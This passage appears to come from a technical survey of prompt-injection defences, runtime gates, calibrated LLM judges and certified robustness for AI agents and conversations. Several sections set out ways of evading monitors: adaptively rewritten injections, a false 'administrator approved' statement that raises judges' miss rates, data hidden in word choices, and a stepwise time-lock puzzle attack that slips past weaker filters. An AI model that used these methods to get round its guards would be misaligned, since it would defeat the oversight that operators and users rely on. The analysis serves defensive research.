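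Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence and 4.2% with Progent. An attack designed to persuade the rule-writing model succeeded 2.6% of the time. They suggest that making the injected text look harmless to the rule-writing model also made it less persuasive to the agent, so the low rate may partly reflect a weak attack. Progent also reduced task completion under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

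They describe this as one small piece of evidence, since it covers one defence, one weak model and one type of attack. Still, it contrasts with the record of defences that try to recognise or resist malicious text. Narisetty and colleagues report that in an earlier study, adaptive attacks broke twelve such defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more broadly, with ten defences and five models. A language model rewrote each injection several times, given only how often earlier versions had worked. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, but the rewritten attacks got past all of them except Progent. Against PIGuard, a detector of injected text, the success rate rose from zero to 28%.

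According to Ma and colleagues, the difference arises because detectors react to the surface of the text, which an attacker can change freely, while Progent limits what the agent may do. They also found that attacks worked much better when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever the content said. These requests are the hardest to combine with noninterference, because the user has asked the agent to let untrusted text determine its actions.

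### Whether the lost flexibility costs too much

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that AgentDojo understates how much these defences limit what agents can do. By their count, only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, with an average of about seven steps. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a message on a checkout page telling the user to log in first.

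CaMeL and two other defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks. Progent also did much worse, because the right permissions are harder to choose when there are more tools. Li and colleagues compared nine defences and judged none of them fit for real use. They designed every task to need a new plan, so their results show how these defences fail on such tasks but not how common the tasks are.

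*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) makes a similar point with a simpler request, "find the quarterly report and send it to Alice". The agent needs the file's identifier to do this, but can learn it only from an untrusted search result. The paper's defence, SARA, lets the agent read everything and then checks whether the user's request supports each proposed call. Attacks succeeded at most 0.63% of the time in its four main tests. But SARA relies on models for these judgements and offers no proof, so a new attack could succeed more often.

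*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind FIDES, concedes that such defences can reduce task completion by up to 30%. But it argues that the usual comparison is unfair, because many real agents, including coding assistants, ask a person to approve every consequential action. It therefore counts the AgentDojo tasks that an agent completes without any approvals. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that must ask before each such action completed 24.3%, and FIDES completed 50.1%. Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies in advance, completed 59.1%.

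Prudentia also lets one approval cover several actions. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of the AgentDojo tasks with about 19 approvals in total, while FIDES completed 75.7% with about 37.

The reply is persuasive for organisations that would otherwise require approval for every payment or message. It is weaker for people who already let agents act alone and accept the risk, because they would lose tasks their agents could otherwise do. The figures also depend on people approving the right things. A user who endorses an email with ten tasks may not notice that an attacker has added an eleventh.

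Beurer-Kellner and colleagues instead suggest that developers stop expecting security from general-purpose agents and build narrower ones. This suits the bill-paying agent, which needs few tools and can follow nearly the same program every month. It suits a shopping assistant much less, because each new website may require steps nobody could have planned.

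## What a runtime check can enforce when the rule depends on meaning

An agent that has to act on what it reads can't have full noninterference, but a gate can still check each action before it takes effect. What the gate can guarantee depends on whether a program can evaluate the rule. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses three rules for an assistant that sends emails and makes payments:

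- It never emails personal data to anyone outside an approved list.
- It never sends any recipient more than a fixed amount in one day.
- Once the user revokes its access, it sends nothing more.

A program can check the daily limit by adding up payments, and the revocation by storing whether permission has been revoked. For the rule on personal data, it can look up the recipient, but something also has to judge whether the email contains personal data. Another model usually makes that judgment, and it sometimes gets it wrong.

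### Rules that a gate can enforce exactly

Ray first assumes a perfect answer to every question that a rule depends on. A gate enforces a policy if it stops every violation and never interferes with a run that obeys the policy. Ray proves that a gate can do this if and only if every violation becomes definite at some point in the history and the gate's software can recognise which histories are still acceptable. The gate then refuses any action that would make the history unacceptable.

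The daily limit meets both conditions. Suppose the limit is £1,000 and the agent has paid a supplier £700 today. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day, so it allows a further £300 but blocks £400. It needs a trusted clock to detect when a new day begins. The theorem does not establish that the policy is a good one, and this gate would let a thief collect £1,000 a day.

The rule "every payment must eventually receive a confirmation" fails the first condition, because a missing confirmation could always arrive later. If the gate blocks the payment, it interferes with runs in which the confirmation would have come. If it allows the payment and no confirmation comes, it can't reverse the payment. Software that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce this rule, but Ray's gate has to decide at once.

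The theorem also covers the rule on personal data, provided that an oracle can tell whether an email contains personal data. That judgment is the only difficult part. An owner can avoid it by forbidding all emails to people outside the list, regardless of content. A program can check this stricter rule, and enforcing it also enforces the original rule, but it blocks every harmless email to those people too.

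### Checking whether a policy forbids anything

Someone who writes a long policy may want to check whether it can ever block anything. Ray calls a policy nontrivial if it forbids at least one sequence of actions. If the rules may use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero, no algorithm can determine for every policy whether it is nontrivial. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so someone could write a policy that blocks an action only if a given program eventually stops. An algorithm that identified nontrivial policies could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which is the halting problem and cannot be solved in general.

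Caps and revocations avoid this because their counters only go up. Under a £1,000 daily cap, all totals above £1,000 are equivalent, so a program needs to consider only whole-pound totals from 0 to 1,001. Payments to one recipient don't affect another's total, so the program can examine a single recipient. The search may take a long time, but it always ends. For the more complicated rules, only this advance check is impossible. A gate can still enforce them during a run by updating the counters after each action.

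### How a fallible judge trades misses for false blocks

For the rule on personal data, the judge gives each proposed email a risk score, and the gate blocks emails that score above a threshold. A miss is a violation that the gate allows, and a false block is an acceptable action that it stops. Suppose a judge's scores fall as follows.

| Score | Share of violations | Share of acceptable actions |
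|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 70% |
| Medium | 30% | 25% |
| High | 60% | 5% |

If the gate blocks only actions with high scores, it misses 40% of violations and wrongly blocks 5% of acceptable actions. If it also blocks medium scores, the figures are 10% and 30%. If it tosses a fair coin for each medium score, they are 25% and 17.5%. These points lie on the ROC curve, and no rule that uses only this score can do better than the curve. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which is also used to find the worst-case classifier in randomized smoothing. The best gate blocks scores in order of how much more common they are among violations than among acceptable actions, starting with the highest ratio.

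Extra processing of the same score can't improve the curve, but new information can. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical tool calls, where the instruction came from the user in one call and from a tool's output in the other. A judge that ignored the instruction's source would be right half the time. A model with 0.5 billion parameters was right 50% of the time, one with 3 billion 56%, and one with 7 billion 97%.

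Ray's main test used 23 judges but gave them much less information. They scored 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, 97 of them users' tasks and 35 attackers' goals. The chance that a judge gave an attacker's goal a higher score than a user's task ranged from 66% to 86%. No judge was clearly better than Gemma-2-9B, at 81%, though the sample was too small to show that the judges were equally good. The judges did not see who had written an instruction or what the agent had done so far, so these percentages may underestimate what a gate with more context could achieve.

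### Setting the threshold from labelled examples

Conformal calibration sets the threshold from past cases with known labels. Suppose an operator has 39 emails that broke the rule on personal data and wants the gate to miss at most 10% of violations. The operator sorts their scores from lowest to highest and uses the fourth as the threshold, because (39 + 1) × 0.10 = 4. The gate blocks every email that scores at or above it.

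If the next violation comes from the same source as the 39 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the combined ranking. The gate misses it only if it takes one of the lowest four, so the chance of a miss is 4/40, or 10%. In general, for n examples and a target α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = (n + 1) × α, rounded down.

The guarantee holds however bad the judge is, but a bad judge needs a low threshold, which blocks many acceptable actions. The calculation assumes exchangeability, meaning that the examples and the new violation were equally likely to appear in any order. The 10% is an average over possible sets of examples and new cases, so a gate built from one unlucky set of 39 could miss more. There is also no perturbation set, so there is no class of emails for which the guarantee covers every member.

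With a 2% target, (39 + 1) × 0.02 is 0.8, which rounds down to zero. No score is then low enough to serve as the threshold, so the method blocks everything, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless. A 1% target needs at least 99 examples, and an agent that takes many actions needs a lower target for each one.

This happened in Ray's test, where each calibration used about half of the 35 attacker goals. With a 5% target, the gate blocked everything for all 23 judges. With a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of the attacker goals but blocked 78% of the user tasks. With a 20% target, it missed about 14% of the attacker goals, but the margin of error reached 26%, so the test could not confirm that the target held.

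Some judges answer only "allow" or "block", so there is no score to adjust. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes how to search for a system prompt that keeps the judge's missed-attack rate below a certified limit while letting through as many harmless requests as possible. The search tries many prompts on the same examples and uses a statistical method that keeps the guarantee valid despite this reuse.

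### What an average can hide

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows that a guarantee that averages over all the fields in an agent's tool calls can hide failures in the fields that matter most. Fields that specify where an action goes, such as recipients and accounts, made up about 12% of the fields in the paper's data. If a guarantee allows violations in 1% of all fields, and they all occur in these destination fields, then about 8% of the destination fields can be wrong. In one test, a gate calibrated to a 10% limit had violations in 2.9% of fields overall, but it let through every recipient or account that the attacker had changed.

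Rahman and colleagues therefore calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of field, which requires enough examples of each. They had between 145 and 531 examples of recipients and accounts per model, enough to certify a 1% limit. For credentials such as passwords, they had at most 22, and the lowest limit they could certify averaged between 7% and 64%, depending on the model. *CORA* (2026), which limits the rate of harmful actions by agents that operate phones, calibrates for whole actions rather than separate fields.

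A model that is wrong too often can meet a target only by abstaining. Suppose it misreads the account number on 24 of 100 bills, and the operator wants errors in at most 10% of the bills it pays. Even if a perfect judge picks out wrong readings, the system has to hold back 16 bills, which leaves 8 errors among 84. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the general formula. If μ is the model's error rate and α is the target, then

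share held back ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

Kotte tested six models on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. At strict error targets, the best of three methods certified 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset and score. Kotte also calibrated the threshold on one dataset and tested it on another whose error rate was above the target. Errors exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases, and adjusting the threshold during the test did not fix this. An ordinary change in the data can therefore break the guarantee without an attacker.

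### When the judge defines the risk

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) provides a statistical guarantee about the text a model writes. A guard model checks each claim as the main model produces it, and if a claim looks unsafe, the system goes back and generates another. The method defines the risk of the final answer as one minus the guard's probability that the answer is safe. It then computes an upper limit on the average risk from a sample of answers. For example, if 200 answers have an average risk of 0.05, the limit is about 0.093 with 95% confidence.

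Kang and colleagues tested the method on two Llama 3.1 models, using harmful requests with GCG suffixes. Every setting they certified for an average risk of 0.10 stayed below it. With stored calculations, the method took less than five seconds per answer, while generating ten answers and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds.

The theorem's proof supports a limit only on the average risk, although its wording suggests a limit on the risk of each answer. A bigger weakness is that the guard defines the risk. If it assigns a dangerous answer a risk of 0.01, both the certificate and the test treat that answer as almost perfectly safe. Generating claims until the guard accepts one may favour dangerous claims that the guard fails to recognise. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the quality of the guard, and that new kinds of requests or attacks could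 make it fail.

### When an attacker changes what the judge reads

Attackers choose their violations to get past the gate, so these don't come from the same source as the calibration examples. Ray models this by keeping the action fixed and letting the attacker change some of the text that the judge reads about it. Let η be the largest increase in the miss rate that such changes can cause at any threshold. If the operator has calibrated the gate to a miss rate of α, then for one action

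chance of a miss under attack ≤ α + η.

If the target is 10% and η is 4%, the operator can restore the guarantee by calibrating to 6%, but this causes more false blocks. If η is 10% or more, this method can meet the target only by blocking everything.

Ray measured the effect of adding a 16-token statement that an administrator had already approved the action. The table shows how often five of the judges missed the 35 attacker goals at a fixed threshold.

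| Judge | Original text | With the false approval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 22.9% | 80.0% |
| Nova Pro | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.6% | 77.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 28.6% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.6% | 14.3% |

The miss rate clearly rose for 8 of the 11 judges tested. It fell for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though possibly by chance. A test like this can only underestimate η, because a different addition might work better.

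A proof about text could supply the missing upper limit on misses. In erase-and-check, by Kumar and colleagues, one of the texts that the filter checks is always the original without the attacker's addition. If an operator calibrated the filter on unaltered violations, the same limit on misses would hold after any addition up to the covered length. Like the original certificate, this limit would not cover rewritten text. The daily cap and the revocation rule don't need such a limit, because the gate checks them without the judge.

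### When blocking changes what the agent does next

Old logs show what an agent did when nothing stopped it, but an agent may try something else after the gate blocks an action. Ray gives an example of two systems that each propose up to two actions. In both, half of the first proposals are violations, and the judge can't distinguish them from the acceptable ones. If the first action is allowed, the second is always acceptable, so without a gate the two systems produce identical logs.

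A gate that must let no violation through has to block every first action. In the first system, the proposal after a block is always acceptable, so the gate can allow it. In the second, half of these proposals are violations, so the gate has to block all of them too. On average, the gate blocks 0.5 acceptable actions per run in the first system and 1.0 in the second. Nobody could find this difference by analyzing the old logs and judge scores.

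Ray then reran an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B on AgentDojo with two different gates, using 949 attacked runs for each condition.

| Judge in the gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks, but mainly by blocking most calls. The drop in successful attacks with the larger judge could be due to chance. In a further 389 matched pairs of runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the smaller judge's gate, and five succeeded only with it. For the larger judge, 29 succeeded only without the gate and 22 only with it. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to the agent changing course after a block, though some may reflect random differences between runs. Either way, an operator needs to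 test the gate with the agent running as well as on recorded actions.

### Why no judge of meaning can be perfect

Better judges would reduce these errors, but proofs show that for some policies no judge can eliminate them. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can answer every question about what programs do by examining their code. Suppose a model writes a program that performs a long calculation and then deletes the user's files. The program is harmful only if the calculation finishes, and no algorithm can determine for every such program whether it will.

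*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce any text, a guard that never makes a mistake exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the policy. The "only if" part holds because such a guard would itself be that algorithm. When no such algorithm exists, every guard that blocks all forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

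The theorem rules out an exact guard for such policies, but it doesn't set a minimum error rate, because a guard's mistakes could all involve texts that hardly anyone would write. It also doesn't apply when outputs have a maximum length, because a finite list of the forbidden ones then exists in principle, though it would be far too long to use. Software that watches the program run doesn't need to predict whether the calculation will finish, because it can stop the program just before it deletes a file. For this reason, Amer and colleagues argue for controlling an agent's actions as they happen instead of judging the text that requests them in advance.

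Glukhov and colleagues also give an argument that applies to texts of limited length. If a policy forbids a text, they argue, it should also forbid any encoded version that the reader can decode. A model that follows instructions can encode its answer in whatever way the user asks, so any harmless-looking answer could be an encoded version of a forbidden one. A filter that doesn't know which codes the reader can decode must therefore forbid everything or allow everything.

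This proof makes the very strong assumption that the reader can use any decoding rule. If a private rule turns "The bill is paid" into malware, the rule already contains the malware. But ordinary encryption needs no such rule, and it can hide a forbidden answer from a filter that reads only the output. The argument therefore rules out a perfect filter on meaning when readers may know secret codes, but ordinary filters remain useful against people who don't use such codes. The argument also still allows standard security measures, such as access controls, and a fixed list of approved answers, though such a list greatly limits what the model can do.

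This means no check of the text alone can guarantee that the email assistant keeps personal data private. An attacker could have it send a phone number in code, or one digit at a time in separate emails. Glukhov and colleagues use the term "mosaic prompt" for attacks of the second kind, which combine permitted pieces into something forbidden. The stricter rule against emailing anyone outside the approved list stops both attacks because it does not depend on the text.

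### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Operators usually want a filter to use less computation than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that an attacker can exploit this difference. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is quick to set up but slow to solve. The solver has to square a number t times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n at each step. There is no known way to share these squarings among many processors. The person who set the puzzle knows the two primes whose product is n, and can use them to reach the answer in a few thousand steps even if t is a billion.

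The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to the puzzle as the key.
2. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits. The attacker uses these bits to make the random word choices in an ordinary, innocent-looking prompt.
3. The model recovers the bits from the word choices, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.
4. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

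The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, that the filter runs much faster than the model, and that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide the bits. It also requires a model built to look for hidden requests, which Ball and colleagues concede is contrived. They prove related results for filters that need not be faster than the model, but those results require a model that cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key.

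A further theorem concerns filters that read the model's answers. It constructs a model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The proof defines harm in terms of the hidden message, so the filter can't practically compute whether an answer is harmful.

These results rule out an efficient filter that guarantees safety for every possible model, including a malicious one, but they do not show that a filter will fail for an ordinary model. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to construct when harm is easy to recognise, so their conclusion that filters outside a model can't make it safe goes too far for actions that are easy to check. For example, a gate that checks payment amounts can detect a £5,000 payment even if the model is malicious, although such a model could still hide personal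 data in the word choices of a friendly email.

### Prompts that bring out rare behaviour

A developer could instead try to build a model that never misbehaves, whatever the prompt. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that training which only makes bad behaviour rare can't guarantee this. They describe the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one that behaves badly and starts with a tiny weight α, and one that behaves well. Each sentence in the prompt that is more typical of the bad source multiplies that source's weight relative to the good one, on average by at least e^β, where β measures how different the two sources are.

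After enough such sentences, the bad source dominates. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences can bring the model's behaviour within ε of the bad source's, on a scale from −1 to 1. From experiments with Llama models, they estimate that ln(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. With ln(1/α) = 18, β = 5 and ε = 0.01, about five sentences are enough, although the bad source starts with a weight of less than two in 100 million.

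In a test on Llama 2 13B, a copy of the model trained to behave badly stood in for the bad source. Text from this copy made the original model start to misbehave after about three sentences. A standard safety prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

The theorem assumes that the bad source behaves badly after any prompt, that the two sources remain different however long the prompt is, and that the attacker can write as much as needed. It does not apply if the chance of the behaviour is exactly zero, but nobody knows how to show that the chance is zero for a large model. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could help in theory, but their formula gives a length that is enough for an attack. Shorter attacks may also work, so a length limit would not be a certificate.

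The result rules out guarantees that rely only on making bad behaviour rare, but not guarantees enforced outside the model. For example, a prompt can make the model request a £5,000 payment, but a runtime check with a £1,000 limit will still block it because the prompt can't change that limit.

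## Certificates over many steps

A payment limit that software enforces is as reliable at the hundredth payment as at the first, but a guarantee that allows a small chance of failure at each step weakens as the steps add up. Suppose an agent provably stays safe with probability at least 0.95 at every step. Over k steps the guarantee is 0.95^k, which is 0.60 for 10 steps, 0.36 for 20 and 0.08 for 50. An operator who wants at least 0.9 for the whole run can allow only two steps. A 20-step run would need about 0.995 at each step, or one failure in 190, and a 100-step run would need about one failure in 950.

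### Why each step needs a worst case

Multiplying the probabilities does not require the steps to be independent. The chance that all steps are safe is always

Pr[step 1 safe] × Pr[step 2 safe, given a safe step 1] × Pr[step 3 safe, given safe steps 1 and 2] × …

Each factor depends on what has happened so far, which an adaptive attacker influences by choosing each move after seeing the previous response. The figure of 0.95 must therefore hold in every safe situation the attacker can bring about, not just on average. Suppose an agent has a 97.5% chance of staying safe at each step in 95 of every 100 situations and a 50% chance in the other five. Its average is about 95%, but an attacker who steers it into one of those five and keeps it there has a 97% chance of success within five steps.

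A union bound, which adds up the chances of failure at each step, never gives a better guarantee than the product pᵏ. It guarantees 1 − k(1 − p), which for p = 0.95 is 0.5 after 10 steps and zero after 20. It also still requires the bound on each step's chance of failure to hold against the attacker.

### One budget for the whole run

The best precedent for a guarantee that doesn't shrink with the number of steps comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to act for a reward. At each step the program observes something, such as a frame of a video game, and chooses an action. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who adds a numerical change to every observation and may choose each change after seeing everything so far. (Aounon Kumar later led the work on erase-and-check.) The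 attacker has one budget B for the whole run. If the changes have lengths d₁, d₂ and so on, then

√(d₁² + d₂² + …) ≤ B.

The defence adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation before the agent acts on it. If the agent reaches a given score with probability p when nobody attacks, it reaches that score under attack with probability at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ ).

This is Cohen and colleagues' bound for a single image, with B in place of the distance d. It does not depend on the number of steps, so with p = 0.95 and B = σ/2, the guarantee is 0.87 whether the game lasts ten steps or a thousand.

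The certificate covers the final score, even if individual actions change. In Pong, for example, a wrong move matters little while the ball is moving away from the paddle. An earlier method certified every action separately, and its guarantee for the whole run failed if a single action could change.

### How the proof survives an attacker who adapts

The proof for a single picture does not cover this attacker. It assumes that the attack only shifts the Gaussian distribution of the noisy inputs. In a two-step run, the agent's first action can reveal something about the noise in its first observation, and the attacker can use this to choose the second change. The two noisy observations together then no longer follow a shifted Gaussian.

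Kumar and colleagues repair the proof by working backwards from the end of the run:

1. An attacker who chooses at random does no better than one who always makes the most damaging choice, so the proof can assume a fixed rule for responding to each history.
2. Spending any leftover budget at the last step never weakens the worst case, so the proof can assume that the attacker spends everything.
3. Once the history before a step is fixed, so is the attacker's change at that step. Gaussian noise looks the same in every direction, so the worst-case damage depends only on the length of the change. Choosing the direction late gains the attacker nothing.
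4. Changes of length 3 and 4 at the last two steps therefore do the same worst-case damage as one change of length 5 at the earlier step, since 3² + 4² = 5².
5. Repeating this merges all the changes into one change of length B to the first observation, before the attacker has seen anything to adapt to. The one-dimensional calculation for a single picture then applies.

They also construct a game and an agent that attain the bound exactly, so improving it requires further assumptions about the task.

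They estimated p from 10,000 runs of each of four simple games. In a pole-balancing task and a one-goal version of Pong, which typically takes about 100 steps, the guaranteed average score was higher than an undefended agent's score under an actual attack. In a full game of Pong, played to 21 goals, the certificate was vacuous. The proof has to allow for a game in which one early change ruins the rest, whereas a lost goal in Pong hardly affects the next one. An attacker also needs a larger budget to affect a longer game, and covering that budget requires more noise in every frame than the agent can tolerate.

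### A fresh allowance at every step

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the attacker a new allowance ε at each of H steps instead of one total. The combined length of the changes can then reach ε√H, so the guarantee weakens as the run gets longer. With ε equal to a tenth of σ, the median score under attack is guaranteed to be at least the 16th percentile of the scores without an attack over 100 steps, but only at least the 2nd percentile over 400 steps.

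Wu and colleagues say that this version of their method cannot defend against an adaptive attacker. Kumar and colleagues' theorem seems to extend the guarantee to such attackers, because an attacker limited to ε per step never exceeds a total budget of ε√H, and putting that total into the theorem's formula gives the same percentiles.

Another version of CROP handles adaptive attackers by searching. At each state, it computes which actions an attacker with allowance ε could force, follows each one, and reports the lowest total reward it finds. This requires a deterministic environment. The number of states to explore can grow exponentially with the number of values that describe a state, and some searches took four to five days.

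*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) extends certificates for total reward to other kinds of change, including changes to a limited number of actions. A count of altered actions is closer to what a language agent faces than a numerical distance, though the experiments also use standard reinforcement learning tasks.

### What language agents lack

Random masking can take the place of Gaussian noise in text, so the lack of Gaussian noise isn't the main obstacle. Suppose an agent masks each token it reads with probability β and keeps the masked version for the rest of the run. The attacker can replace at most d tokens over the whole run and must choose each replacement before the agent draws its mask. Even if the attacker adapts to earlier steps, the masks hide every replacement with probability at least β^d, and the run then goes exactly as it would have without an attack. If the masked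 agent succeeds with probability p without an attack, it therefore succeeds under attack with probability at least p − (1 − β^d). This is the same bound as for a single text, and it holds for a run of any length.

But even when 90% of the tokens are hidden, the formula covers only about five replaced tokens, and few real attackers would stop at five. AgentDojo's standard injection is far longer, and every new web page, email or message gives an attacker room to add more text. The proof requires a limit on how many tokens an attacker can change over the whole run, and usually nothing enforces one.

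The other ingredients are also harder to obtain outside games. Researchers can replay a game 10,000 times to estimate p, and a program computes the score. Certifying an agent that pays bills would require a simulator that matches its real suppliers, files and websites, because the certificate holds only for the environment in which p was measured. It would also require a score that a program can compute, such as the amount of money sent to unapproved accounts.

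### When the defender takes several looks

A defence can also have several steps while the attacker makes only one change. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) studies a classifier that processes a noisy picture, uses the result to choose what to examine next, and then processes the picture again with fresh noise. The proof uses differential privacy, a theory that limits how much a noisy answer can reveal about a small change in the data. If the answers reveal very little about an alteration to the picture, a label based on them can depend only slightly on that alteration.

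With two possible labels and looks that use noise levels σ₁ to σ_k, the certified radius is

Φ⁻¹(p_A) / √(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k²).

Two looks with noise σ = 1 give the same radius as one look with σ = 0.71. Averaging two looks planned in advance would also give that radius, so letting the second look depend on the first does not reduce the radius.

Lyu and colleagues use the first step to find the parts of the image that matter and hide the rest. If the attacker can change each pixel only slightly, hiding pixels reduces the total possible change, so the second step needs less noise. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 1.6 percentage points. An agent that reads an unchanged document several times is in a similar position. The theorem does not cover an attacker who writes the next document after seeing what the agent did with the last one.

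### Conversation as a game against an attacker

In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to certify whole conversations with a language model. They use a state-adversarial Markov decision process, a reinforcement-learning model in which a system moves from state to state while an attacker tampers with what the system observes. The state is an embedding of the conversation so far. At each turn, the attacker sees the state and sends any message within a fixed number of character edits of a reference message. The language model replies, and the conversation moves to a new state, which is either safe or unsafe. They aim to certify the lowest probability, over all such attackers, that all k turns are safe.

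If p is the lowest chance of staying safe for one turn from any safe state, then p^k is a valid lower bound on the chance of staying safe for k turns. Liu and colleagues prove that nobody can improve this bound without knowing more about the system. Their proof uses a model that keeps no memory between turns and is safe with probability p on each turn, whatever the attacker writes, so its chance of staying safe for k turns is exactly p^k.

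To get a better certificate, they divide the states into regions called modes, which might correspond to topics. One number for each mode gives the worst-case chance of staying safe and in that mode for another turn, and one for each pair of modes gives the worst-case chance of staying safe while moving between them. If the modes don't overlap, the certificate is the product of these numbers along the worst route through the modes.

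In their example, a conversation has 20 turns and changes mode three times. The chance of safety is at least 0.98 for a turn within a mode and 0.7 for a change of mode. The new bound is

0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³ ≈ 0.243,

while the simple product with p = 0.9 is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.122.

These numbers are inconsistent because p, the lowest chance from any state, cannot be 0.9 if changing mode is safe with probability as low as 0.7. With p = 0.7, the simple product would be 0.0008, which makes the improvement look far larger. But the example assumes that the attacker changes mode only three times. An attacker who could change mode on every turn would reduce the new bound to 0.7²⁰, the same 0.0008. Modes therefore help only if something stops the attacker from repeating the most dangerous move. Software could do this by ending a conversation after the third change of mode, but the threat model has no such rule.

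### Whether safety persists

The paper's other idea is persistence. A state's margin is its distance from the nearest unsafe state. A system is persistent if, from every safe state and against every allowed attacker, there is a probability of at least β that the next state is safe and has a margin at least 1 − α times the current one. The probability of k safe turns in a row is then at least β^k.

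Under Liu and colleagues' definitions, β can never be greater than p, so the bound β^k cannot improve on p^k as they suggest. Persistence requires the next state to be safe and also to keep most of its margin, so if persistence has probability at least β from every safe state, safety alone does too. They report β = 0.79 and p = 0.78 for LLaMA-2, which must reflect errors in the estimates. The bound β^k also still shrinks exponentially, and with β = 0.98 it falls to 0.67 after 20 turns.

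Their final certificate combines modes with persistence. Multiplied out, its formula equals the bound from modes alone, reduced by a factor of β for every change of mode, so the combined bound can never be higher. For LLaMA-2 over five turns, however, they report 0.36 for the combination and 0.34 for modes alone. If both figures rest on the same estimates, at least one must be wrong.

### What the certified figures are worth

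Liu and colleagues tested six models, allowing up to five character edits per turn. All six models were several generations old by late 2026. The table shows results for three of them. The last two columns give the share of 100 test conversations in which every turn was safe.

| Model | Turns | Certified | Simple product | Safe under random edits | Safe under scripted escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
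| GPT-4o | 5 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 73% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 85% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 70% | 58% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 66% | 55% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 10 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 49% | 38% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 30% | 22% |

As stated, the best certificate allows failure in nearly half of all five-turn conversations, and the figure for LLaMA-2 over 20 turns guarantees almost nothing.

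The figures also cover very little of what an attacker would do. In the paper's example of gradual persuasion, the user asks about home improvement, then security systems, how locks work and which tools locksmiths use, and finally requests a tutorial on picking a lock. The guarantee allows for five edits per message, which covers typing errors in these questions but not an attacker who asks different ones. Liu and colleagues state that their formal guarantee does not extend to persuasion.

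Even for typing errors, the numbers are estimates, not proven worst cases. The theorem requires the lowest chance of safety over every state in a mode and every allowed message, but the experiments count the safe replies to 100 randomly altered prompts for each mode. There are more than 10¹⁶ ways to replace five characters in a 50-character message, and an attacker would look for the worst one. An average over random edits is not a lower bound on that worst case. Randomized smoothing would also require noise in the deployed system and a correction for the attacker's shift, and the paper describes neither in its experiments.

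The modes have a similar weakness. The theorem requires them to cover every safe state, but Liu and colleagues built them by grouping 500 safe conversations and gave each group a boundary that excludes the most distant tenth of its own members. An attacker's conversation could easily lie outside all the modes, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

The sample size alone would limit the result. If all 100 replies were safe, the 95% lower confidence limit on the chance of a safe reply would be 0.970 per turn. Over 20 turns, the limit would fall to 0.970²⁰, or about 0.55. Reaching 0.9 over 20 turns would take about 570 replies, all of them safe, and this still assumes that random samples represent the worst case. Sampling whole conversations would avoid having to multiply per-turn limits, but the result would cover only the kind of attack in the sample.

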